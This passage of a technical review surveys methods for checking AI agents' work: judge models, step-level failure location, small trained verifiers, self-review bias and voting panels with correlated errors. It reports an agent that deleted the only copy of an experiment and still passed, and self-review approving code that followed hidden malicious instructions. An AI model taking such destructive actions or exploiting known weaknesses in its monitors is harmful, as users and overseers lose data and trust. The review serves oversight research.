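In a controlled test, Ma and colleagues placed the correct value either near the start of a tool result or past the point where the judges' view was cut off, and left a wrong value visible in both cases. The judges' AUROC was 0.92 or higher when they could see the correct value and 0.40 to 0.49 when they could not, and they often preferred the visible wrong value. AUROC recovered for three of the judges when they were given the full history.

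Searching the history for the proposed value can make checking less reliable. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that occurred somewhere in the hidden history and showed the judges the surrounding text. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of them. The text always contained the proposed value because the search had looked for it. MARCO's check has the same weakness when an owner mentions two merchant IDs.

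Their solution, DEREF, has a separate model read the full history without seeing the proposed value. This model writes down what the value should be and where it comes from, and the judge compares that with the proposed value. In the test with the hidden source, this raised the AUROC to at least 0.98 for every judge. However, the judges now depend on that model. When Ma and colleagues replaced the correct value in the model's notes with a wrong one, acceptance of correct arguments fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks.

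### Checking actions against the environment

A program can check some arguments directly. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extracts the conditions that a coding agent's action relies on, such as the existence of a file or Python module, and looks them up before the action runs. On 2,508 actions from failed runs, the method had a precision of 94.0% and an F1 of 0.82, compared with an F1 of about 0.60 for the best judge. It took a median of 1.5 milliseconds, while the judge took almost 18 seconds.

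Most of the errors that StateMirror targets would produce an error message anyway, so its main benefit is speed. In a live test on 79 tasks, it cut running time by 15.8% without reducing the number of tasks solved. It can't detect that an agent has opened the wrong file if that file exists.

MIRAGE-Bench covers a wider range of hallucinated actions. Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six environments, found points where a hallucination was likely, and saved the full context at each one. Each model then had to choose the next action from the same context, which made the test repeatable. In one example, an agent tries to switch from a chat with Mike to a chat with Mark, but the screen still shows the chat with Mike, so an agent that ignores this sends Mark's password to Mike.

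Among the models that completed the test in 2025, the share of hallucinated actions ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. Impossible goals caused many errors, and pop-up windows caused almost none. These rates come from deliberately difficult moments and from models that newer ones have replaced. The judge model, o4-mini, agreed with human labels in only 75.6% of 160 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

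### Bad, missing and scattered evidence

A checker inherits the errors in its evidence, including wrong numbers from API calls that failed without reporting an error. Old evidence can support a claim that is no longer true or appear to refute one that has become true. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs the checker that a figure for another year does not by itself refute a claim about this year. It also warns against using evidence about something else with the same name, such as Mercury the planet and mercury the element.

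A claim can look unsupported because the checker received only part of the evidence. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), the scoring script at first cut every cited passage to 1,500 characters before passing it to the checker. A similar cut would remove the last line of a long test log, leaving the checker with no evidence for or against the claim that every test passed. A harness should therefore distinguish claims that the full record does not support from claims that were checked against only part of the record.

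Some claims can only be checked by combining several sources. To verify that errors began after a software update, for example, a checker needs the time of the update from one log and the time of the first error from another. Neither log alone supports the claim, so a checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time will reject it. Letting the checker combine passages solves this but gives it more chances to make mistakes.

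Claims that something is absent have no passage to check them against. *RankJudge* (2026) tells its checker to skip most of them, on the grounds that they are impossible to verify one by one. Agents often make such claims, for example "I changed no other files". An agent's harness can check this better than a document checker can, because it can record every file change and compare the complete list with the claim. But if the agent can also change files through a program the harness doesn't monitor, the list may be incomplete and can't confirm the claim.

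## A second model that reviews the agent's work

An agent can do the wrong work and report it truthfully, so checking its claims against evidence will not reveal the mistake. A judge model can catch it because it reads the user's request together with the agent's steps. But the judge must find the relevant evidence itself, often among dozens or hundreds of steps, whereas a grounding checker receives a claim and the document that bears on it.

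### What a judge reads and returns

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical prompt for the judge. It contains the task, a short description of the environment, a definition of an error, and every step of the run. The steps are numbered from 0, and each includes the agent's thought, its action and the result. The judge returns the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if it finds none.

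That number covers both whether the run went wrong and the first mistake, which is the earliest step at which it went wrong. Knowing that a run went wrong is enough to decide to hold back the result, but an engineer who wants to fix the cause also needs to know the first mistake. A judge can correctly flag a run but pick the wrong step, for example by blaming one that only inherited an earlier error.

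Many judges give only a verdict on the whole run, and they differ in how much of it they see. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), the judge of a coding agent receives the bug report and the finished patch, but no test results. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compares direct judges, which receive the whole run in one prompt, with agentic judges, which use tools to select and open screenshots and logs.

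### Deciding whether a run succeeded

AgentHorizon tests whether a reviewer can detect competent work on the wrong request. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Lù and colleagues then matched each recording with the other instruction in its pair. In one case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the 115-step recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it as requested.

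GPT-5.5 with tools was the best judge on the 528 hardest items, which were chosen because three other models often misjudged them. It rejected 90.0% of the mismatched recordings, but also 28.2% of the valid ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, judging directly, without tools, rejected only 6.2% of the valid recordings but accepted 38.5% of the mismatched ones. Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9% and lowered Qwen's from 77.6% to 70.4%. On the easier items, GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6%.

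Judges of web agents also do fairly well. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested them on AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs with expert labels. GPT-5.6 with reasoning had an AUROC of about 0.92 and Claude Opus about 0.93, while Kev-4B, a small model built for such decisions, reached 0.89. As with other AUROCs for whole runs, these scores may partly reflect task difficulty.

Results are much weaker on long runs in software projects and command-line environments. TRAVERSE, a benchmark by Rahman and colleagues, tests whether a judge can tell if a run contains a mistake. The best F1 was 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on computer-use runs, which take place in a terminal. Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is far easier than locating it. However, these scores are only slightly above the 67.5% and 85.7% that a judge would get by flagging every run, because 51% of the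 software runs and 75% of the computer-use runs contain a mistake. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged about 55% of the software runs and 80% of the computer-use runs that had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 68% of the faulty software runs. The judges beat flagging every run by a wider margin on shorter runs that analysed biological data, with a best F1 of 80.0% compared with 54%.

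### Defining the responsible step

To mark a judge's answer about where a run went wrong, researchers need a definition of the responsible step. AgentHallu uses a counterfactual one. Let y(τ) be the result of trajectory τ and y* the correct result. Replace step t with a correct version, let the agent continue from there, and call the new trajectory τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The candidate steps are those whose correction would turn the wrong result into the right one:

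H(τ) = {t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y*}

The responsible step t* is the earliest member of H(τ).

Suppose the shop's agent finds the order in step 1, chooses the larger red kettle in step 2, exchanges the item in step 3 and quotes $8 in step 4. Correcting only the quote would leave the customer with the wrong kettle. Correcting step 2 or step 3 would fix the result, so H = {2, 3} and the responsible step is 2.

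This definition works less well when a run has two independent mistakes that each ruin the result. If the agent would still make the second mistake after someone corrects the first, no single correction fixes the result, so H is empty. Such runs may be common, since Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs.

TRAVERSE defines the first mistake differently, as the earliest decision that led away from a solution and was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. A reasonable choice that turns out badly therefore doesn't count, and an agent can still solve the task after making a first mistake.

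### How often judges find the step

AgentHallu contains 693 trajectories averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of them include hallucinations. Liu and colleagues tested 13 models on it in January 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate at identifying the step that caused the hallucination, at 41.1%, compared with 8.7% for guessing.

| Type of hallucination | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of five proprietary models | Guessing |
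|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 54.9% | 10.3% |
| Human interaction | 50.7% | 47.9% | 7.4% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 34.6% | 8.8% |
| Planning | 25.4% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| Tool use | 14.6% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| All | 41.1% | 35.7% | 8.7% |

Tool-use faults, such as a wrong argument or a missing call, were the hardest. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest on them, at 19.4%. A judge can often spot a reasoning error in the text itself, but it must track the state of the environment to spot a wrong tool call.

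The judges would do better on ordinary runs than these figures suggest, because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases. They ran four models on the trajectories beforehand and dropped every trajectory on which all four agreed. Those four models were also among the 13 tested. Even human annotators found the task hard, and initially agreed on the responsible step in 77.9% of cases.

Showing the judge one more step at a time, and stopping when it reported a hallucination, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%. This used more than three times as many tokens and slightly lowered the F1 score for detecting hallucinated runs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), an earlier benchmark whose definition AgentHallu builds on, also found that reading incrementally helps locate the step that caused the failure.

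TRAVERSE, from September 2026, has longer runs and newer judges. Its 1,423 runs come from real attempts at software, computer-use and science tasks. Rahman and colleagues describe the runs as 20 to 200 steps long, but some are shorter, and the science runs average about ten steps. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. Their agreement on the step, corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect. A third person resolved disagreements.

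| Judge | Software, exact step | Software, within 3 steps | Computer use, exact step | Computer use, within 3 steps | Science, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 32.4% | 22.7% | 39.9% | 52.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 31.5% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.1% | 30.7% | 32.2% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
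| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% | 39.5% |

The best judge found the exact step in 26.8% of faulty software runs and 32.3% of faulty computer-use runs. Judges missed some of these steps because they didn't flag the run as faulty at all. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the faulty software runs, and in those it named the right step about 23% of the time, similar to GPT-5.5's 27%. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the right one in about half of the cases, which can still help an engineer debug a run. But a harness that rolls runs back automatically needs a step before the damage, and an answer within three steps may come after it.

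### Newer judges and longer logs

Judges released since then still have trouble with long records. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave judges tools to read the logs and tested them on several benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 found the earliest harmful passage in three of 33 research runs, and GPT-5.5 found it in six.

Raj and colleagues argue that judges settle on a plausible explanation before they have read enough. Their method, Continual Search, prompts the judge three more times after its first answer to challenge that answer and look for evidence it has not read. As a control, they prompted other judges only to reconsider. They tested both methods on 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens, where the judge had to name the type of root cause. Opus 4.8's F1 rose from 0.471 to 0.608 with Continual Search but only to 0.479 with the control.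 GPT-5.5 reached 0.569 with either method, so for that model extra turns alone were enough. On the 33 research runs, Continual Search raised the number of correct locations only from three to five for Opus 4.8 and from six to eight for GPT-5.5.

Further prompting made the judges worse on short runs. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 43.7% on a benchmark whose median run was 2,400 tokens, probably because it had already read the whole run and the prompts pushed it to change its answer. A stronger model did not help much either. On another set of long runs, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.498 after Continual Search, and the cheaper Sonnet 5 scored 0.505.

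### What happens after the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues also analysed how failures develop in a larger collection of 2,518 runs. After a first mistake, the agent still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. These rates varied widely between domains. Agents on software tasks overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases but solved the task in 72%, whereas agents on computer-use tasks usually noticed it but solved only 19%. The researchers attribute this difference to feedback, because software projects have tests that expose errors and confirm fixes.

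They suggest that a verifier could warn an agent in time to recover. But in their data, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to recovery within a domain. Software agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed, and computer-use agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. A warning may therefore need to come with something the agent lacks, such as a test or the missing fact. However, these figures rely on models' judgements of whether an agent had noticed, and an outside warning may arrive sooner than the agent's own realisation.

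Errors also came in clusters. In software runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer-use runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. The researchers interpret this as one error causing the next. That must often be true, since later steps build on earlier results, but some tasks are harder throughout, which would produce clusters even if no error caused another.

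About 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. A judge that reads only the end of a run would miss most of these failures.

Agents did harm in some runs that were scored as solved. In one, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then completed its task, and the run passed. A safety audit of the collection found an irreversible, destructive action in between 3 and 14 solved runs, or roughly 0.3% to 1.2% of them, depending on which model judged the runs. The audit also flagged 65 unsafe actions across all runs. Human annotators looking for task errors had marked 54% of these steps as correct. Asking a judge for the first mistake is therefore a poor way to find harm, and an engineer should ask about harm separately.

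### Training a small verifier

Rahman and colleagues used their labels to train Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the judges in the table have. They started from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, and trained it in two stages.

The labels mark only which steps are wrong, so the researchers first needed explanations for Scout to imitate. They gave Gemini 3 Flash each trajectory and its correct labels, asked it to explain every verdict, and kept only explanations whose verdicts matched the labels. They then trained Scout to reproduce these explanations on 1,904 software and computer-use runs.

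In the second stage, reinforcement learning, Scout wrote four analyses of each run, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. For a run with mistakes, the score was

r = 0.7 × R_c × R_i + 0.3 × V

R_c is the share of correct steps that Scout labels as correct, R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels as incorrect, and V is 1 if its verdict on the whole run is right and 0 otherwise. For a run without mistakes, the product is replaced by a term that is 1 only if Scout labels every step as correct.

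Multiplying R_c and R_i, rather than averaging them, matters because most steps are correct. If Scout labels every step correct in a run with 18 correct steps and two incorrect ones, the average is 0.5 even though Scout found no mistakes, while the product is 0. If it catches one incorrect step and wrongly flags two correct ones, the product is 0.44. The verdict term gives Scout something to learn from early in training, before it can find any mistakes.

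Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges did on 258 runs kept out of training. The researchers report that it could also locate mistakes in the science runs, although its training included none from that domain. These results suggest that locating mistakes depends more on suitable training than on size. But the method needs human labels for individual steps, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes as costly and often ambiguous.

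### Choosing among finished runs

A verifier can also improve results through best-of-N selection. The agent attempts a task N times, the verifier scores each finished run, and the harness keeps the run with the highest score. Scout's score is the probability it gives to the answer "Yes" when asked whether the run is correct.

| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one attempt | 81.8% | 75.6% |
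| Gemini 3.0 Flash chooses | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chooses | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Scout chooses | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, each run five times in this test, so the gain from 81.8% to 90.2% is equivalent to seven or eight tasks. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with about three runs each, the gain was 2.4 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.8% of those tasks in a single attempt, 1.2 points below Scout's selection.

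These gains show that Scout can tell better runs from worse ones on the same task, where it can't rely on differences in task difficulty. They don't measure how well it would detect mistakes while an agent is working, because selection needs only a correct ranking. If three runs score 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94 and only the top one succeeded, Scout picks the right run, but an alarm set to go off below 0.5 would miss both failures. An alarm should also flag every run when all of them fail, a case where selection gains nothing.

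Scout also scores a run only after reading all of it, which is too late to prevent damage such as a deleted directory. A monitor that has to stop bad actions must judge them from the steps so far. A test of real-time detection would show the verifier each run one step at a time and count how many mistakes it flagged before they did damage and how many sound runs it interrupted.

### Leniency toward a model's own work

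The cheapest judge is the agent's own model, and many coding agents review their own changes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested whether models are too lenient when they judge their own work. Models rated an action either in the conversation where they had produced it or in a new conversation, where the same action appeared in the user's message.

When a model rated its own code patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the turn after it wrote the patch, and 0.89 in the same turn. The drop came mainly from higher ratings for incorrect patches. In one test, self-review made the model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. More reasoning did not consistently help. Telling the model that it had written the patch had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the conversation's structure. A harness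 can avoid much of this bias by sending the action to a new conversation for review. The bias was much weaker when the model rated other models' actions, so tests on those actions would largely miss the problem.

A model can still be lenient toward its own work when it reviews that work in a new conversation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of whether outputs met criteria that a program could verify. It divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, right on 97% of the criteria, so its high ratio probably comes from dividing one small error rate by another. On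 instructions such as "no commas", most ratios were slightly above 1.

This leniency could arise without favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it in the same way when checking the code. Judges from other model families are less likely to share the misunderstanding. Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

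Other studies disagree about how common self-preference is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many earlier measurements confused bias with quality, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this by comparing how a judge and a group of outside judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answers more favourably than the outsiders did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no self-preference when judges did not know who had made each selection. Its judges assessed lists of story constraints chosen from a shared pool, so the models' writing style and wording could not affect the scores. The two results are compatible if the bias comes more from an answer's content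 and wording than from the name attached to it. Labels still had an effect in the story test, where judges rated a selection higher when told it was their own.

The evidence that judges favour their own model family is weaker for whole agent runs. Li made 14 comparisons between how a judge treated its own family and how it treated other agents. The judge was significantly more lenient toward its own family in two and significantly harsher in one. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 with human judges on 36 runs by GPT-5.5. Both models passed one run fewer than the humans did (2.8 percentage points), so Terra did not favour a model from its own provider here.

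### Convincing failures from stronger agents

Judges can also be too lenient toward capable agents from any provider. Li had three models judge patches from 35 coding agents for the same 250 bugs, then compared their verdicts with the results of the project's tests. For the typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that failed the tests, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66%. The judges could not run the tests, and the tests are sometimes wrong, but these rates are high for a check that might approve a release.

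The judges were more likely to accept failed patches from agents that solved more bugs. On the same bugs, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. One explanation is that a strong agent's failed patch looks more like a real fix. To test whether the agent's closing message misled the judges, Li showed it to them in randomly chosen cases and found no significant increase in false acceptance.

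An upgrade can therefore look better than it is. One change to a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent lowered its success rate by 0.4 points according to the tests, but raised it by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. Using a judge's error rates on the old version to correct its scores for the new one made the comparison less accurate. Across 20 pairs of versions, this correction raised the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points, because the judges made different mistakes on the new version's patches.

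## Panels of several models

A single judge model misses many faults and may share the misunderstanding that caused them. Engineers therefore combine models in three main ways. They compare the answers that different models give to the same question, have a panel of judges vote on an action before the harness runs it, or let models debate by reading one another's answers and revising their own. All three work only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

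### The arithmetic of a veto

Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of faulty actions, and the harness blocks an action if either judge objects. A fault gets through only if both judges miss it, which happens for 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent. If the misses have correlation r, the share that gets through is 0.04 + 0.16r. That is 12% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1, where the second judge catches no faults that the first misses.

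This is the earlier formula for two correlated steps, with miss rates in place of success rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies it to pairs of models. By this formula, choosing more accurate judges can reduce the chance that both miss by more than choosing judges whose misses are less correlated. If that chance is 12%, halving the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it to 8%, but halving both miss rates from 20% to 10% lowers it to 5.5%.

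A veto also increases false alarms. The table shows three ways to combine three independent judges that each miss 20% of faults and wrongly reject 10% of sound actions.

| The harness blocks an action if | Faults missed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| any judge objects | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| at least two judges object | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| all three judges object | 48.8% | 0.1% |

Only the majority rule improves on a single judge in both columns. A veto makes sense for actions such as deleting a database, where a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm.

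*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more judges, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often all of them fail. If three judges each miss 20% of faults and every pair is uncorrelated, any two judges both miss 4%, but all three could miss anywhere from 0 to 4%. An engineer has to measure that share directly on labelled cases.

### How often models make the same mistake

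Counting how often two models agree would overstate what they have in common, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions had more options, pairs chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

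Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which rose as models became more capable. They compute (c − e)/(1 − e), where c is how often two models agree and e is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% by chance, so if they agree on 91%, the score is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

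Goel and colleagues also tested nine models as judges of 39 others. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Therefore, using a judge from another company may not remove the leniency models show toward their own work.

Two papers from 2026 also found that models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

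These figures are compatible with the earlier finding that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. That comparison covered all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can expose many errors when it knows the answer, but when it doesn't, it often makes the same mistake.

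Multiple-choice tests can also hide failures that all models share, because with enough models, one of them may guess correctly. Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right with options, but without them there were 10 that no model got right. The result without options is more relevant to agents, which usually have no list to choose from when they write a command or fill in an argument.

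### Different companies, similar errors

Choosing judges from different companies, a common way to seek independence, has only a small benefit. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether 15 open models accepted false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict from its hidden states. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Some cross-family pairs contained less accurate models, which offset part of the benefit. When the researchers removed that imbalance, the gain was still at most about one percentage point.

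Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli converted the average correlation r between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

A panel of k = 9 judges with a correlation of r = 0.39 is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number from 2.2 to 1.9. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different model families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

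When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The task probably exaggerates this failure, since people often disagree about such sentences and the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 annotators. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. The panel was still more accurate when it was unanimous (90.9%) than when it was split (63.1%), so a harness can use a split as a reason to look more closely, without taking unanimity as proof.

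### Panels and the best single model

A panel can score below its best member because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Kohli's panel scored 72.0% on the main dataset, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge, but the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the three other datasets. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Chen found that, averaged over 455 combinations, votes among three models scored about 10 points below the best member on hard questions and 2 points below it on easier ones.

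A panel can protect an engineer from choosing a poor model when there are no labelled cases to show which model is best. Mixing models works better when they are about equally accurate. On one benchmark, Chen compared votes by three different models with votes by three samples from the best model. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples and 0.42 between different models, and the mixed vote was 2.7 points more accurate on average. If judges' misses were correlated to the same degree, two judges that each miss 20% of faults would both miss the same 16.8% of faults if they were the same model, and the same 10.7% if they were different models. On a mathematics benchmark, the gain from mixing models was smaller and not statistically significant.

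### Finding hallucinations by comparing models

Comparing answers from several models extends the methods that sample one model repeatedly. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from two or more models and computes their semantic entropy. Suppose two models are each asked ten times who designed a town library. Each model gives the same name every time, but the two names differ. Computed separately, each model's entropy is 0, so neither answer looks doubtful. The pooled answers split evenly, so their entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69, which shows that at least one model is wrong. If both models repeat the same wrong name, the pooled entropy stays at 0.

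A panel can also outvote a model that repeats its own hallucination, but this takes at least three models, because a disagreement between two shows that something is wrong but not which model to believe.

*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) computes separate scores for disagreement within a model and disagreement between models, then takes a weighted average. It found that existing detectors were already close to the best result possible from one model's own samples, so further improvement required new information. A second model's answers provided some new information, and the weighted average came close to the best result possible with both models' answers.

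An engineer can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, both have made an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 both also accept the true one. The check detects those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, in which both models accept only the false claim. It therefore gives a minimum rate of shared error, and is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves.

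### A vote on changes to cloud systems

He and Yu designed Semantic Quorum Assurance to stop harmful changes such as the deletion of the backup folder. The agent can't change the cloud system directly. Each proposed change goes through five steps:

1. The agent submits a contract that lists what it wants to change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as that a usable backup exists.
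2. The system attaches an evidence chain, a signed record of the agent's observations, tool results and stated reasons.
3. The system scores the risk of the change and selects two to seven validators. These are judges with different underlying models and roles, such as security auditor, database administrator or backup reviewer. They can read relevant system data but can't change anything.
4. Each validator approves or rejects the change. The system adds up the approvals, multiplying each one by the validator's weight and confidence, and compares the total with a threshold that rises with risk.
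5. Validators in critical roles can veto the change by rejecting it with high confidence, regardless of the total.

The risk score starts from the largest of three values, which reflect the scope and privileges of the change, how hard it is to reverse, and how sensitive the data is. Because the score uses the largest value instead of the average, an irreversible deletion gets a high score even if the data is not sensitive. Missing or old evidence raises the score further. The confidence in step 4 is the validator's stated confidence, adjusted for its past accuracy.

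Suppose a change needs a total weighted confidence of 2.0 to pass, and three validators, each with a weight of 1, approve it with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their total of 2.4 is enough. But if a veto requires a confidence of 0.8 and the backup reviewer rejects the change with a confidence of 0.95, the system blocks it.

He and Yu tested the system on 500 invented scenarios involving cloud servers, databases and access permissions. They labelled 310 as safe, 150 as unsafe and 40 as ambiguous, and used 100 of the 500 to calibrate the system. The main results cover the remaining 250 safe and 120 unsafe scenarios, each run five times.

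| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel that uses one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full system without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full system with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The full system reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5% to 0.3%, or about 2 of 600 trials. It also rejected fewer safe changes than the agent's own review. Much of the benefit came from specific roles, since replacing them with generic ones raised unsafe approvals to 14.8%. The median delay was 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones, and each check cost between half a cent and eight cents on average.

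These results probably overstate how well the system would work elsewhere, because He and Yu built both the system and the test, including the scenario templates and labelling rules, and two authors checked the labels. The 18.5% baseline is also weak, because models are lenient when they review their own work in the same conversation. A better comparison would give one strong independent judge the same data and all the role instructions. The panel with one small model doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either, because the full system also included stronger models.

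The main results exclude the 40 ambiguous scenarios, which lacked the information needed to tell whether the change was safe. Excluding them makes the error rates well defined, but real agents also face such cases. In the unsafe scenarios, the validators could receive the deciding fact, such as system data showing that a volume held the only usable backup. Validators that saw only the folder name "active" could misread it just as the agent did, even if their models came from different companies.

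He and Yu also simulated higher correlations between the validators' failures. Unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and 8.4% at 1. The signatures in the system prove that the required validators voted on the exact change, but not that their votes were correct.

### Does redundancy guarantee reliability?

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make a much stronger claim for voting. Their system splits a task into small actions, sends each action to five model calls, groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is close, it adds calls, up to 13. They say this redundancy guarantees reliable outputs. They also say that even if each call is wrong 5% of the time, the system reaches 3.4 errors per million actions, the Six Sigma target in manufacturing.

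The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Under that assumption, at least three of five calls are wrong with probability

10(0.05³)(0.95²) + 5(0.05⁴)(0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.116%

With 13 calls, the chance of a wrong majority is about one in a million. Patel and colleagues present the error rates as results from three business applications, but in their appendix they calculate them from this formula. The rates are predictions that assume independence, so they can't be evidence for it.

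The system's own correlation figure undermines the claim. Patel and colleagues put the error correlation between different model families at 0.08, far below the average of 0.39 among Kohli's judges. They model correlation r as a chance r that all the calls succeed or fail together, which gives an error rate of

(1 − r)P + rp

where p is the error rate of one call and P is the error rate of the vote under independence. With r = 0.08 and p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. To reach 3.4 per million with 13 calls, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues instead report that the system tolerates a correlation of up to about 0.99, because they solved the inequality incorrectly.

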